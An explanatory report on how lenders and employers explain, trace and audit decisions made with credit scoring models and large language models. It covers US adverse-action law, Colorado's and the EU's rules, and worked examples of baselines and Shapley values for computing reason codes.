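# Explaining and tracing decisions when auditing large AI models

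## What do explaining, tracing and auditing a decision mean?

Explaining, tracing and auditing are ways of accounting for a decision that a computer model made or helped to make. An explanation is a reason the decision-maker owes the person concerned. A trace is evidence of what caused the model's output. An audit is a check by someone else against a standard. Much of the practice developed around fairly small statistical models, especially those lenders use to score borrowers. Lenders are now also adopting newer kinds of AI. According to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), banks use AI to rate business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without revising their internal rules to match.

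### Models, features and scores

A model is a procedure that turns input data into an estimate. US bank regulators use a narrower definition in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which requires the procedure to be complex and to apply statistical, economic or financial theory. This excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. Each named input to a model is a feature. A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that determine how much each feature counts, and training sets those numbers from past cases.

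Credit scores are the familiar example. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *What is a credit score?*, a US government page for borrowers, defines a score as a prediction of how someone will handle credit, such as how likely they are to repay a loan on time. Most scores run from 300 to 850. The formula that produces the score is called a scoring model, and its features usually include a person's bill-paying history, the share of available credit in use and the age of the accounts. Each person has more than one score because the result depends on the formula, the source of the data and the day of the calculation.

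Developers build a scoring model from a table of past borrowers. For the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), staff built a model using published rules that mimicked industry practice. They obtained the credit records of 301,536 people for 30 June 2003, with 312 ready-made features for each person, such as the age of the oldest account. They then checked how these people had paid over the following 18 months. Anyone with an account 90 days or more overdue, or with a bankruptcy, repossession or debt collection, counted as bad. Anyone with a clean record, or only one short delay, counted as good. Staff dropped the people in between and those whose records held too little to score, which left 200,437. A computer procedure divided each feature into ranges, keeping a cut only where the people on either side of it had a statistically significant difference in repayment.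 Another procedure chose which features went into the model. Commercial developers often add their own judgement to such rules and usually work from data on a million people or more.

The lender sets a cut-off score, approves applicants above it and refuses those below. Moving the cut-off changes who gets a loan without changing any scores, so a refusal always has at least two causes, the applicant's score and the cut-off the lender chose.

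### One applicant, two ways to decide

A hypothetical loan applicant uses 90% of her credit limit, paid late 10 months ago, and has 4 years of credit history. The 90% looks bad because experts advise staying at or below 30%, according to a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau leaflet. Her credit history is of medium length. In a Federal Reserve example of how a developer might divide the age of the oldest account into ranges, four years falls in the middle range, from three to seven years.

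A lender could put these three numbers into a scoring model, or give her application letter to a large language model and ask for a recommendation. The letter may state the same three facts in sentences that also convey a tone, perhaps with a reason for the late payment and some words about her job.

A large language model has billions of parameters and is trained on large amounts of text. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its input is called the prompt, which here is the lender's instructions followed by her letter. The model uses the prompt to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. Each calculation produces many intermediate numbers, which are called the model's internal activity. This activity differs with each prompt, but the parameters are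 the same for every applicant whose prompt goes to the same version of the model.

Such models are a type of general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as AI that can perform many kinds of task. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few lenders will spend that much to screen loan applications, so a lender will nearly always use a language model that another company trained.

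US regulators treat the two routes differently. The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and two other agencies covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic. The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text or images, as "novel and rapidly evolving", and they expect each bank to work out suitable controls for it. The guidance is not binding, but it gives a bank's staff and its examiners a shared understanding of what checking a scoring model involves.

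### The reason she gets, and whether it is true

Suppose the lender refuses her. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on credit risk, points out that in most jurisdictions she then has a right to know why, and that the lender's supervisor has an interest in whether the stated reason is the one that led to the refusal. A reason may satisfy her without answering the supervisor's question. "Your credit history is too short" is clear and sounds like something a lender would care about, but it may have had little effect on the decision.

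Researchers describe this gap with the words "plausible" and "faithful", and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urge them not to confuse the two. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. If the 90% caused most of the reduction in the applicant's score, the sentence about her short history is plausible but unfaithful, and she may wait two years for her history to lengthen when paying down a card would have helped her more. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

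An explanation can help people without reflecting how the model reached its answer, so asking whether people find it helpful is not a sufficient test. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because a sensible-looking highlight is a sign of a right answer, yet the highlights have no connection with how the system reached that answer. For this reason, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve what they set out to do, as separate from plausibility and faithfulness. Readers also can't judge faithfulness by examining the explanation, because anyone who understood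 the model well enough to do so would not need an explanation.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than the full calculation leaves something out, so it will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a strictly faithful explanation "will likely never be found". They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs. A lender, for example, would ask whether the reasons it sends out are faithful enough for the people who receive them.

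### What a trace can follow

Answering that requires evidence of cause, which can come from four places: the inputs, the internal computation, the training data, and the record of what people and software did. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) cover the first three in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use "attribution" to mean scoring how much each possible cause influenced a given output. They argue that researchers in all three areas use much the same techniques, such as changing one thing and measuring how much the output changes, and differ mainly in what they choose to change.

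Explaining an output by its inputs means asking how much each input contributed to it. The scoring model has three named inputs, whereas a letter is free text. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) notes that many explanation methods presuppose a table with clearly defined features, which makes them awkward to apply to free text. Sun describes the common workaround, which is to treat every token as an input and give each one an importance score.

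The internal computation is whatever happens between input and output. A simple scoring model may only find the range each number falls into, look up the weight for that range and add the weights. A language model is a large network, and an analyst may study a single neuron (one small calculating unit), a whole layer of neurons, or a circuit, which is a small part of the network that seems to carry out one behaviour.

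A trace through the training data goes further back, to the past cases that shaped the parameters. Zhang and colleagues describe the most direct test, which is to remove one case, retrain the model and see what changes. For the scoring model, a case is a past borrower who did or did not repay, while for the language model it is a piece of text, usually one unrelated to lending. Even for a small model, a lender cannot always see the cases. The Federal Reserve and other regulators warn that a bank that buys a model from a vendor may not receive the underlying code, data or methodology.

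The record is a different kind of evidence because it covers events around the model. *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposed that organisations record who their data came from, what happened to it as it moved through their systems, how those systems were configured and what staff did. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Its audit trail is a chronological log designed to reveal tampering. The log links technical facts, such as the model version, to human decisions, such as who approved the model's release.

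Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for tracing with an imaginary bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows the chatbot's guidance, and the bank's underwriters later find the recommended mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile. To investigate, the bank has to establish which version of the model was running that day, which standard instructions and settings were active, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many organisations, they write, this information is scattered across log files, configuration files and email threads. A complete log would answer all these questions, but it would not show why that version, with those settings, recommended that mortgage.

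Some official standards use "traceability" to mean only the record, which can mislead. One control from NIST, the US standards institute, requires organisations to be able to trace security-relevant actions to the entity on whose behalf they happened. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), which quotes the control, treats traceability as a matter of how things relate to one another, and whether an action was justified as a further question. A lender could meet the NIST control in full, with every query to the language model logged under an employee's name, and still not know which words in the applicant's letter affected the decision.

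### What an audit adds

The applicant wants the reason for one decision, whereas an auditor usually wants to know whether the lender's claims are true or its practice meets a standard, and may never look at her case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance about them. Within an audit, the paper distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or describes what a system or an organisation is like. For example, an auditor could verify a claim by the lender that its model never receives an applicant's postcode, or evaluate the model by comparing how often it approves men and women.

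How independent "someone else" must be depends on the setting. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors with deep access to non-public information to check the developers of the most capable AI systems, because a company that checks its own work has a conflict of interest. The bank guidance instead recommends "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts who may work for the bank but should be independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing to get things changed.

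An audit does not always require a trace. An auditor can calculate approval rates for two groups by counting decisions, without knowing why the model refused a given person. But an auditor who wants to check the reasons in refusal letters needs at least one of the four kinds of evidence.

### What makes the three numbers traceable

If the lender scores her three numbers, an outsider who has the scoring model can break the refusal into its parts and reconstruct it. This depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook when the whole case fits on one line of a table. The following sections test each assumption for both small and large models.

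1. The inputs are named and few. Her case has three, and even the 312 features in the Federal Reserve's data each came with a definition.
2. The rule is fixed, and the lender can run it again. The same three numbers give the same score tomorrow, or in two years' time when she complains.
3. The training data is a table that the lender can inspect, with a row for each past borrower and a column that shows who repaid.
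4. An analyst can read the computation from beginning to end, and a second analyst, working alone, would read it the same way.
5. The stated reason comes out of the model itself. Someone calculates it from the formula that produced her score, and does not make it up afterwards to suit the result.

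## What reasons does the law require when a model counts against someone?

A US lender that refuses the applicant with 90% credit use must give her specific reasons, whether it calculated a score from three numbers or had a language model read her letter. US credit law does not require an employer to give her reasons if it rejects her based on her own application. In the European Union, a company that lets software make such a decision must explain the procedure if she asks. Some of the other rules in this area are still proposals, have been postponed, or were guidance that has been withdrawn.

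### What a US lender must tell an applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age. Since 1976 it has required them to give reasons when they take "adverse action", which includes refusing an application, closing an account or worsening its terms. Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must send an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them, in which case she has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer.

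The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The official interpretations of Regulation B add that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This amounts to requiring faithful reasons, so a lender can't cite an applicant's short credit history if it refused her because of her credit use.

When a lender notifies an applicant that it has turned her down, Regulation B doesn't let it just cite its internal standards or policies, or just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The second reason is true of everyone the scoring model turns down, so it gives her nothing to dispute or change. It also defeats the purposes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2024), gives for these notices in its Circular 2023-03. The notices help expose discrimination because lenders have to explain themselves, and they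 help people improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake.

Lenders usually give no more than four reasons. Regulation B sets no number, but its official interpretations advise that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, and forbid a lender to leave out any factor that was a principal reason. A lender can easily follow both instructions when a model has three features, but they could conflict if a refusal resulted from many small effects, none much larger than the rest.

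A lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against someone. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. So "proportion of credit limit in use" is an acceptable reason for refusing the applicant, even though it doesn't tell her that 90% is too high or what figure would have been low enough. The lender must name the real factor even when its connection with repayment is unclear, and the official interpretations give the age of a car as an example.

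### When someone else supplied the score

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds a separate duty when lenders buy a credit score from an outside company, as many do. It applies to anyone, including employers, landlords and insurers, who takes adverse action based even partly on a consumer report, which is a file on a person from a company such as a credit bureau. If they used a credit score, they must disclose it along with the "key factors" that lowered it, in order of their effect. The list is normally limited to four factors, but the number of recent credit inquiries can be added as a fifth.

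Key factors explain the score and ECOA reasons explain the lender's decision, so a lender can't substitute one for the other under the official interpretations of Regulation B. If the score the lender bought is mediocre because of the applicant's late payment, but the lender refuses her because her income is too low for the loan, the late payment is a key factor and the low income is the ECOA reason.

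This division leaves a large gap in hiring. ECOA covers only credit, and the FCRA applies only when the employer used a consumer report. If an employer has a language model rank CVs using only what the candidates sent in, neither statute requires the employer to give rejected candidates reasons.

### The CFPB's guidance on complex models

Neither statute makes an exception for models that are hard to explain. In Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022, the CFPB said that relying on a complex algorithm did not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons, even if the algorithm was a "black-box" model that the lender did not understand well enough to explain. On this reading, a lender that can't find the reasons can't lawfully use the model to refuse people credit.

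Circular 2023-03 followed in September 2023 and dealt with a narrower problem. The CFPB offers lenders a sample notice with a checklist of common reasons, but some lenders had models that used data from outside the application and the credit file. The CFPB told them not to tick the nearest item when it was not the real reason, but to change the form or tick "other" and write the reason in. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, the CFPB wrote, "insufficient projected income" would probably not comply, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of future earnings. If a lender cut a credit limit because of where a customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would probably have to give details such as the type of shop or goods. The shopping example resembles a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged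 that the card company CompuCredit had limited credit lines partly because customers used businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs.

The same reasoning poses a problem for a lender that uses a language model. The model's output might depend on the tone of the applicant's letter, which no checklist of reasons includes. The lender would have to state tone as the reason, so it would first have to find out that tone had affected the output.

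The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which publishes legal guides for consumers' lawyers, notes that the CFPB criticised none of them individually. The agency objected to guidance that adds to the compliance burden, and wanted time to review each document. NCLC has an interest in keeping the old arguments usable, but it is hard to dispute its main legal point that the withdrawal did not change the statute, Regulation B or the official interpretations. The circulars had never imposed duties of their own, and much of the second one is quoted from those three sources.

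The withdrawal removed the CFPB's opinion on the harder cases. A court could decide either way on whether "purchasing history" is specific enough. The agency has also announced that it won't prioritise enforcing the withdrawn guidance, which leaves more of the enforcement to bank regulators, the Federal Trade Commission and applicants who sue. A separate change in 2026 ended liability under Regulation B for disparate impact, meaning practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group, but that matters more for audits than for notices.

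### Colorado's law and its unfinished rules

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 about credit, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential public services. It applies to automated systems that "materially influence" a decision, which means that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. For example, a tool that recommends refusing a loan is covered if the recommendation affects what the loan officer decides, but a tool that only summarises the applicant's letter for the officer is not.

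After an adverse outcome, the company that used the system has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain how the person affected can find out the system's name, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data it used. They can correct wrong data and ask for a human review where that is commercially reasonable. The Act does not expressly entitle them to the principal reasons for the outcome. Only the human reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the system's output.

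The state attorney general proposed a regulation that would add the reasons to the notice. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* of August 2026 would require the notice to give the principal reasons specifically and accurately. Citing internal policies would not be enough, as under Regulation B, but citing "credit score and length of employment" would be. If the system inferred something about the person, such as her socioeconomic status, the notice would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. If the decision relied on a score, she would have to receive the score.

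Some of the draft's examples are less demanding. It accepts "health condition information" as a specific reason, though this tells the person only what kind of data was used, not what the data showed. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on a later version of the rules, illustrates the problem using the example of a job applicant. If she is told only "employment information", she has nothing to investigate. If she learns that the employer's records showed four months of relevant experience when twelve were required, she can check the records or question how the employer applied the requirement.

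#### If the vendor can't supply the reasons

Under the August draft, a company breaks the disclosure duty if it can't explain how its system influenced the decision or used the person's data, or if it can't accurately give the principal reasons. The law firm Fisher Phillips concludes in *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI-assisted hiring and employment decisions* that an employer can't use a tool for employment decisions in Colorado if the vendor can't produce the principal reasons behind an individual output.

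The Act gives this reading some support. A company must provide the system's details and data sources only to the extent that the vendor has passed them on, but the Act does not limit the description of the system's role in this way. The draft treats the principal reasons as part of that description, so a company could not leave out a reason just because the vendor hadn't supplied it. A trade secret might justify leaving one out, since the Act lets a company withhold trade secrets if it tells the person that it has done so.

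The Act also requires vendors to give their customers the information reasonably necessary to write these notices, and the draft recommends that they add instructions, where appropriate, for working out the main factors behind an output. But a vendor has these disclosure duties only if it marketed, configured or contracted the system for such decisions. A lender that pastes letters into a general-purpose language model may therefore have no right to any of this information but still owe the applicant an explanation.

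#### Whether the rules will hold

Colorado's rules were still proposals in late October. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the department filed the first draft on 11 August and took comments until 26 October. It issued a revised draft on 6 October, so the final rules may not keep the August wording. EPIC, a privacy group that testified at the hearing on 26 October, wants stronger rules because it thinks companies could use the draft to avoid responsibility.

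Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues for the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions go beyond the Act. The October draft presumes that a system materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw an output about the person and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a loan officer may independently reach the same conclusion as the system. That point is fair, but the draft allows the presumption to be rebutted, including with evidence that the officer independently reviewed substantial information. Without a presumption of this kind, a lender could deny that the system had any influence whenever a person signed the final decision.

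A lawsuit adds to the uncertainty. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended after the AI company xAI sued in April. But xAI was challenging the 2024 law that the new Act replaced, and it is unclear from the report how far the suspension covers the new Act. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave the scheduled start date of 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk, in *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026), makes that date conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules, but the Act's section on effective dates contains no such condition. Crenshaw's letter quotes a promise by the attorney general to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". That promise matters because only the attorney general can enforce these disclosure duties, but it doesn't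 bind later decisions.

The new law would probably change little about the reasons a lender must give for refusing a loan. The August draft lets a lender rely on its ECOA notice if it sends the notice within 30 days of the decision and adds the information about the system, the data and the applicant's rights. The draft would matter more where federal law requires no notice, as with the employer that ranks CVs.

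California's regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, and they give people more access to how a system works. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a person can ask what the output was and how the system processed their information to produce it, including the parameters. However, the regulations apply only where a business uses the output without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they understand the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information and have authority to change the decision.

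### What a European company must explain

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a similar right. When software alone makes a decision about a person that has legal or similarly significant effects, Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The rule can therefore apply to a credit agency even when the lender makes the final choice.

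The Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" requires in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment indicated that she could not be trusted to pay. CK asked how the assessment worked, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her. Dun & Bradstreet objected that the information was a trade secret and lost, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the order decided that the company had already disclosed enough. CK appealed, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

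The Court held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, because its purpose is to let her challenge the decision. The Court therefore ruled out just handing over a complex formula. A formula may describe a scoring model exactly, but most people could not use it to find a mistake, and the same is true of a detailed description of every step. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it.

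The Court also suggested that it might be enough for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to differ for the decision to differ. The lender might tell the loan applicant, for example, that it would have approved her at 50% credit use. That would help her more than the phrase "proportion of credit limit in use", which Regulation B would accept. The Court left the national court to decide what was sufficient in CK's case.

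If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person can see. A national law can't exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Colorado's Act is easier on companies here, because they decide what to withhold and only have to tell the person that they have withheld something.

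#### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR right does not apply when a loan officer reads the model's recommendation, considers it seriously and then decides, because software did not make the decision alone. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant for such cases. It covers decisions that a company bases on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness or screening job applicants. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

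The AI Act originally made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 then amended the Act as part of a postponement of duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed this postponement in November 2025. It was to delay the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set most of the duties for them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for credit and hiring systems. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

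If the final regulation keeps that structure, Article 86 already applies, but the high-risk classification rules it depends on do not yet apply. A lender could then argue that no system counts as high-risk until those rules take effect. An applicant could answer that the Act's list of high-risk uses already includes credit scoring, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay it. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, an applicant can't count on getting an explanation under Article 86.

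### Factors, procedures and roles

| Law or document | What it requires or covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | The principal factors behind a lender's decision | In force |
| FCRA | The key factors that lowered a credit score | In force |
| CFPB Circulars 2022-03 and 2023-03 | How the ECOA duty applies to complex models | Guidance, withdrawn May 2025 |
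| Colorado SB 26-189 | The role of the system | Enacted, applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado draft rules | The principal reasons for the outcome | Proposed August 2026, revised October |
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles actually applied | In force, on request |
| AI Act Article 86 | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision | Original date 2 August 2026, affected by the postponement |

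Suppose the lender gave the applicant's letter to a language model, the model recommended refusal and a loan officer agreed. The system's role is the easiest thing to report about a large model, because the lender can describe it from its own records without knowing why the model recommended refusal. But that description doesn't tell the applicant what to dispute or change. Article 86 may require more, depending on how courts read "main elements of the decision".

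Explaining the procedure is harder. The lender could truthfully write that a language model read the letter and compared it with the lender's instructions, but that would be true of every application. To meet the standard in the Dun & Bradstreet case, the lender would need to explain how the model used this applicant's data to reach this result.

A lender can satisfy ECOA with a few words, as long as they name the right factor. It can look for that factor in a scoring model's formula, but with the letter it would have to establish whether the model's output was due to the 90%, the late payment or something in the way she wrote.

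## How are the reasons for a credit decision computed?

A lender with a simple scoring model can find its reasons by arithmetic. It compares each of the applicant's features with a reference value, called the baseline, and calculates how much each difference lowered her score. It then ranks these losses, merges the ones that concern the same thing and turns the largest into sentences for the notice. But the lender has to choose the baseline, and a different baseline can change the main reason.

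### From the application to a score

Suppose the lender's model is

log-odds of repaying = 0.5 − 3u + 0.02m + 0.1y

where u is the share of her credit limit in use, m is the number of months since a late payment and y is her years of credit history. The odds of repaying are the chance that she repays divided by the chance that she doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a score of 0 means an even chance. The model counts at most 60 months and 20 years. Statisticians call a model of this form a logistic regression.

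The applicant has u = 0.9, m = 10 and y = 4. Her score is 0.5 − 2.7 + 0.2 + 0.4 = −1.6, which corresponds to a 17% chance of repaying. The lender approves applicants who score at least 0, which corresponds to a 50% chance, so it refuses her. A real lender would require a much higher chance, but a cut-off of 0 keeps the arithmetic simple.

Traditional scorecards divide each feature into ranges instead of fitting a straight line to it. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) explains that each range gets a "weight of evidence", which summarises how common the range is among defaulters relative to other borrowers. If 30% of defaulters and 10% of other borrowers used more than 80% of their credit limits, that range would have a weight of log 3, or about 1.1. Developers multiply the weight by a fitted coefficient to get the points for that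 range. The points add up like the terms of the formula, so the rest of the procedure is the same.

### Choosing a baseline

One way to compute the reasons is to multiply each coefficient in a logistic regression by the applicant's value for that feature, as *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does. For this applicant, the result is −2.7 for credit use, +0.2 for the late payment and +0.4 for her history. Credit use is the only feature that lowers her score, and paying late ten months ago appears to have helped her. This is because the method compares her with an applicant whose values are all zero, who uses no credit, paid late this month and has no credit history. That is a strange comparison unless the developer has rescaled the features so that zero means average.

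A lender can instead choose the baseline deliberately, such as the average approved applicant, who uses 30% of the limit, last paid late 45 months ago and has 9 years of history. The shortfall on each feature is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the baseline value and hers. Relative to this baseline, her credit use lowers her score by 3 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 1.8, her late payment by 0.02 × (45 − 10) = 0.7 and her short history by 0.1 × (9 − 4) = 0.5. The total is 3.0, which equals the gap between her score of −1.6 and the baseline's 1.4.

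The table repeats the calculation for two other baselines, with the baseline values in brackets.

| Feature | Her value | Shortfall against the average approved applicant | Shortfall against the best possible values | Shortfall against applicants just above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 90% | 1.8 (30%) | 2.7 (0%) | 0.6 (70%) |
| Months since late payment | 10 | 0.7 (45) | 1.0 (60) | 0.8 (50) |
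| Years of history | 4 | 0.5 (9) | 1.6 (20) | 0.7 (11) |
| Total gap | | 3.0 | 5.3 | 2.1 |

Credit use ranks first among the reasons when she is compared with the average approved applicant or with the best possible values. When she is compared with people who only just passed, the late payment ranks first and credit use ranks last, even though the model and her application are the same. People just above the cut-off also use a lot of their credit, so her credit use does little to explain why she scored lower than they did.

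With three features, the lender can list all of them. A model with dozens has more than the notice can fit, so the baseline affects which reasons the applicant learns about. If this lender gave only two reasons and used the baseline just above the cut-off, it would leave out credit use, the one thing she could change within months.

The official interpretations of Regulation B describe two acceptable baselines: the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the average among all applicants. They also accept other methods that produce substantially similar results. The CFPB's archived post *Innovation spotlight* notes that these examples date from 1982 and that lenders may be unsure how to apply them to AI models. The agency later added a warning that the post's description of the law is incomplete.

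Lenders often set the baseline at or near the maximum of each feature, according to *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) by Nair, Feng and colleagues, who worked in model risk at the bank Wells Fargo. They think the median or another percentile would be more reasonable. The table shows one problem with using the maximum. Hardly anyone has 20 years of history, yet using that as the baseline more than triples the shortfall for history.

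*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for a baseline close to the approval line. This fits the purpose of the law well, because a notice is supposed to show a refused applicant where she fell short of qualifying, not how she differs from an excellent borrower. But "close to the line" could mean the average person who barely passed or the approved profile most like hers, and these can produce different reasons.

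### From features to sentences

Ranking the shortfalls works badly when several features measure nearly the same thing. Nair and colleagues built a model of credit card default with ten features, using simulated data on 50,000 customers, and compared a refused applicant with a favourable profile. The features that contributed most to the gap between the two were the number of accounts overdue in the past year (31%), the amount overdue (29%), the length of credit history (27%) and the number of accounts overdue in the past six months (17%). Three of the four reasons in the notice would have concerned the same unpaid bills. When they merged the ten features into five groups, overdue payments accounted for 76% of the gap and credit history for 30%. These add up to more than 100% because the applicant's balances counted slightly in the applicant's favour.

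The lender then matches each feature or group to a reason code. In the running example, u might become "proportion of credit limit in use", m "recent late payment" and y "length of credit history". Lenders often automate this step, but someone has to decide which code each feature or group gets. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) note in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* that codes can be easier to understand than feature names, but that a lender may lose a lot of information by compressing hundreds or thousands of features into four codes.

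Some reasons come from rules applied outside the model. If a lender refuses everyone with a bankruptcy on file, calculations on the score won't reveal that rule, so staff have to add it to the list of reasons separately.

The last step is to check that the shortfalls add up to the gap between the two scores and that each code matches a feature that counted against the applicant. The lender can also put a baseline value into her application and score it again. With credit use at 30%, she would score 0.2 and get the loan. Moving her late payment back to 45 months would raise her score only to −0.9, and nine years of history would raise it only to −1.1. This test can mislead when two features matter only in combination.

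### When features interact

In the formula above, 90% credit use lowers the score by the same amount whatever else is in the file. In boosted trees, a popular type of credit model, the effect of one feature can depend on the value of another, which is called an interaction. A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether credit use exceeds 80% and then whether the last late payment was within a year. Boosting adds up many small trees, fitting each new one to the errors that the earlier ones left. Interactions can arise because a single tree can test several features in turn.

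Suppose the lender adds an interaction to its formula that subtracts a further 1.0 from the score of anyone who uses more than 80% of her limit and also paid late within the past 12 months. The applicant did both, so her score drops to −2.6 and her gap to the average approved applicant grows to 4.0. To divide up this gap, the lender could start from the baseline and swap in her values one at a time. If it swaps in credit use first, that lowers the score by 1.8, and the late payment then lowers it by 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.7. If it swaps in the late payment first, that lowers the score by 0.7, and credit use then lowers it by 2.8. The extra 1.0 is always attributed to whichever of the two features is swapped in later.

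The Shapley value solves this by averaging over every order. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from a cooperative game among the players. Three features have six possible orders, and credit use precedes the late payment in half of them. Credit use therefore gets 2.3, the late payment 1.2 and the short history 0.5, which add up to 4.0. In general, the value for feature k is

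$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq K \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

K is the set of all n features, and S is any group of them that leaves out k. v(S) is how far the score falls below the baseline score when the features in S take the applicant's values and the rest keep the baseline's. The square bracket is the extra loss from adding k to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before k. For credit use, the extra loss is 1.8 in groups without the late payment and 2.8 in groups with it. Each of these two sets of groups has a combined weight of one half, so the result is again 2.3.

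Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, a feature that never changes anything must get zero, two features that always have the same effect must get equal shares, and each feature's share in a sum of two games must be the sum of its shares in each game. Nair and colleagues proposed explaining refusals with Baseline Shapley, the version that uses a single baseline profile. It requires one run of the model for every combination of features, so each extra feature doubles the number of runs. They consider it practical for up to about 20 features, or roughly a million runs per applicant.

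Splitting an interaction evenly can leave out a reason the applicant needs to know. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which short history and high credit use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5 on their own. The Shapley values give short history and high credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would name the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting the credit use alone would remove the full 4. If the credit bureau had recorded it wrongly, the applicant would not know from the notice that she should check it.

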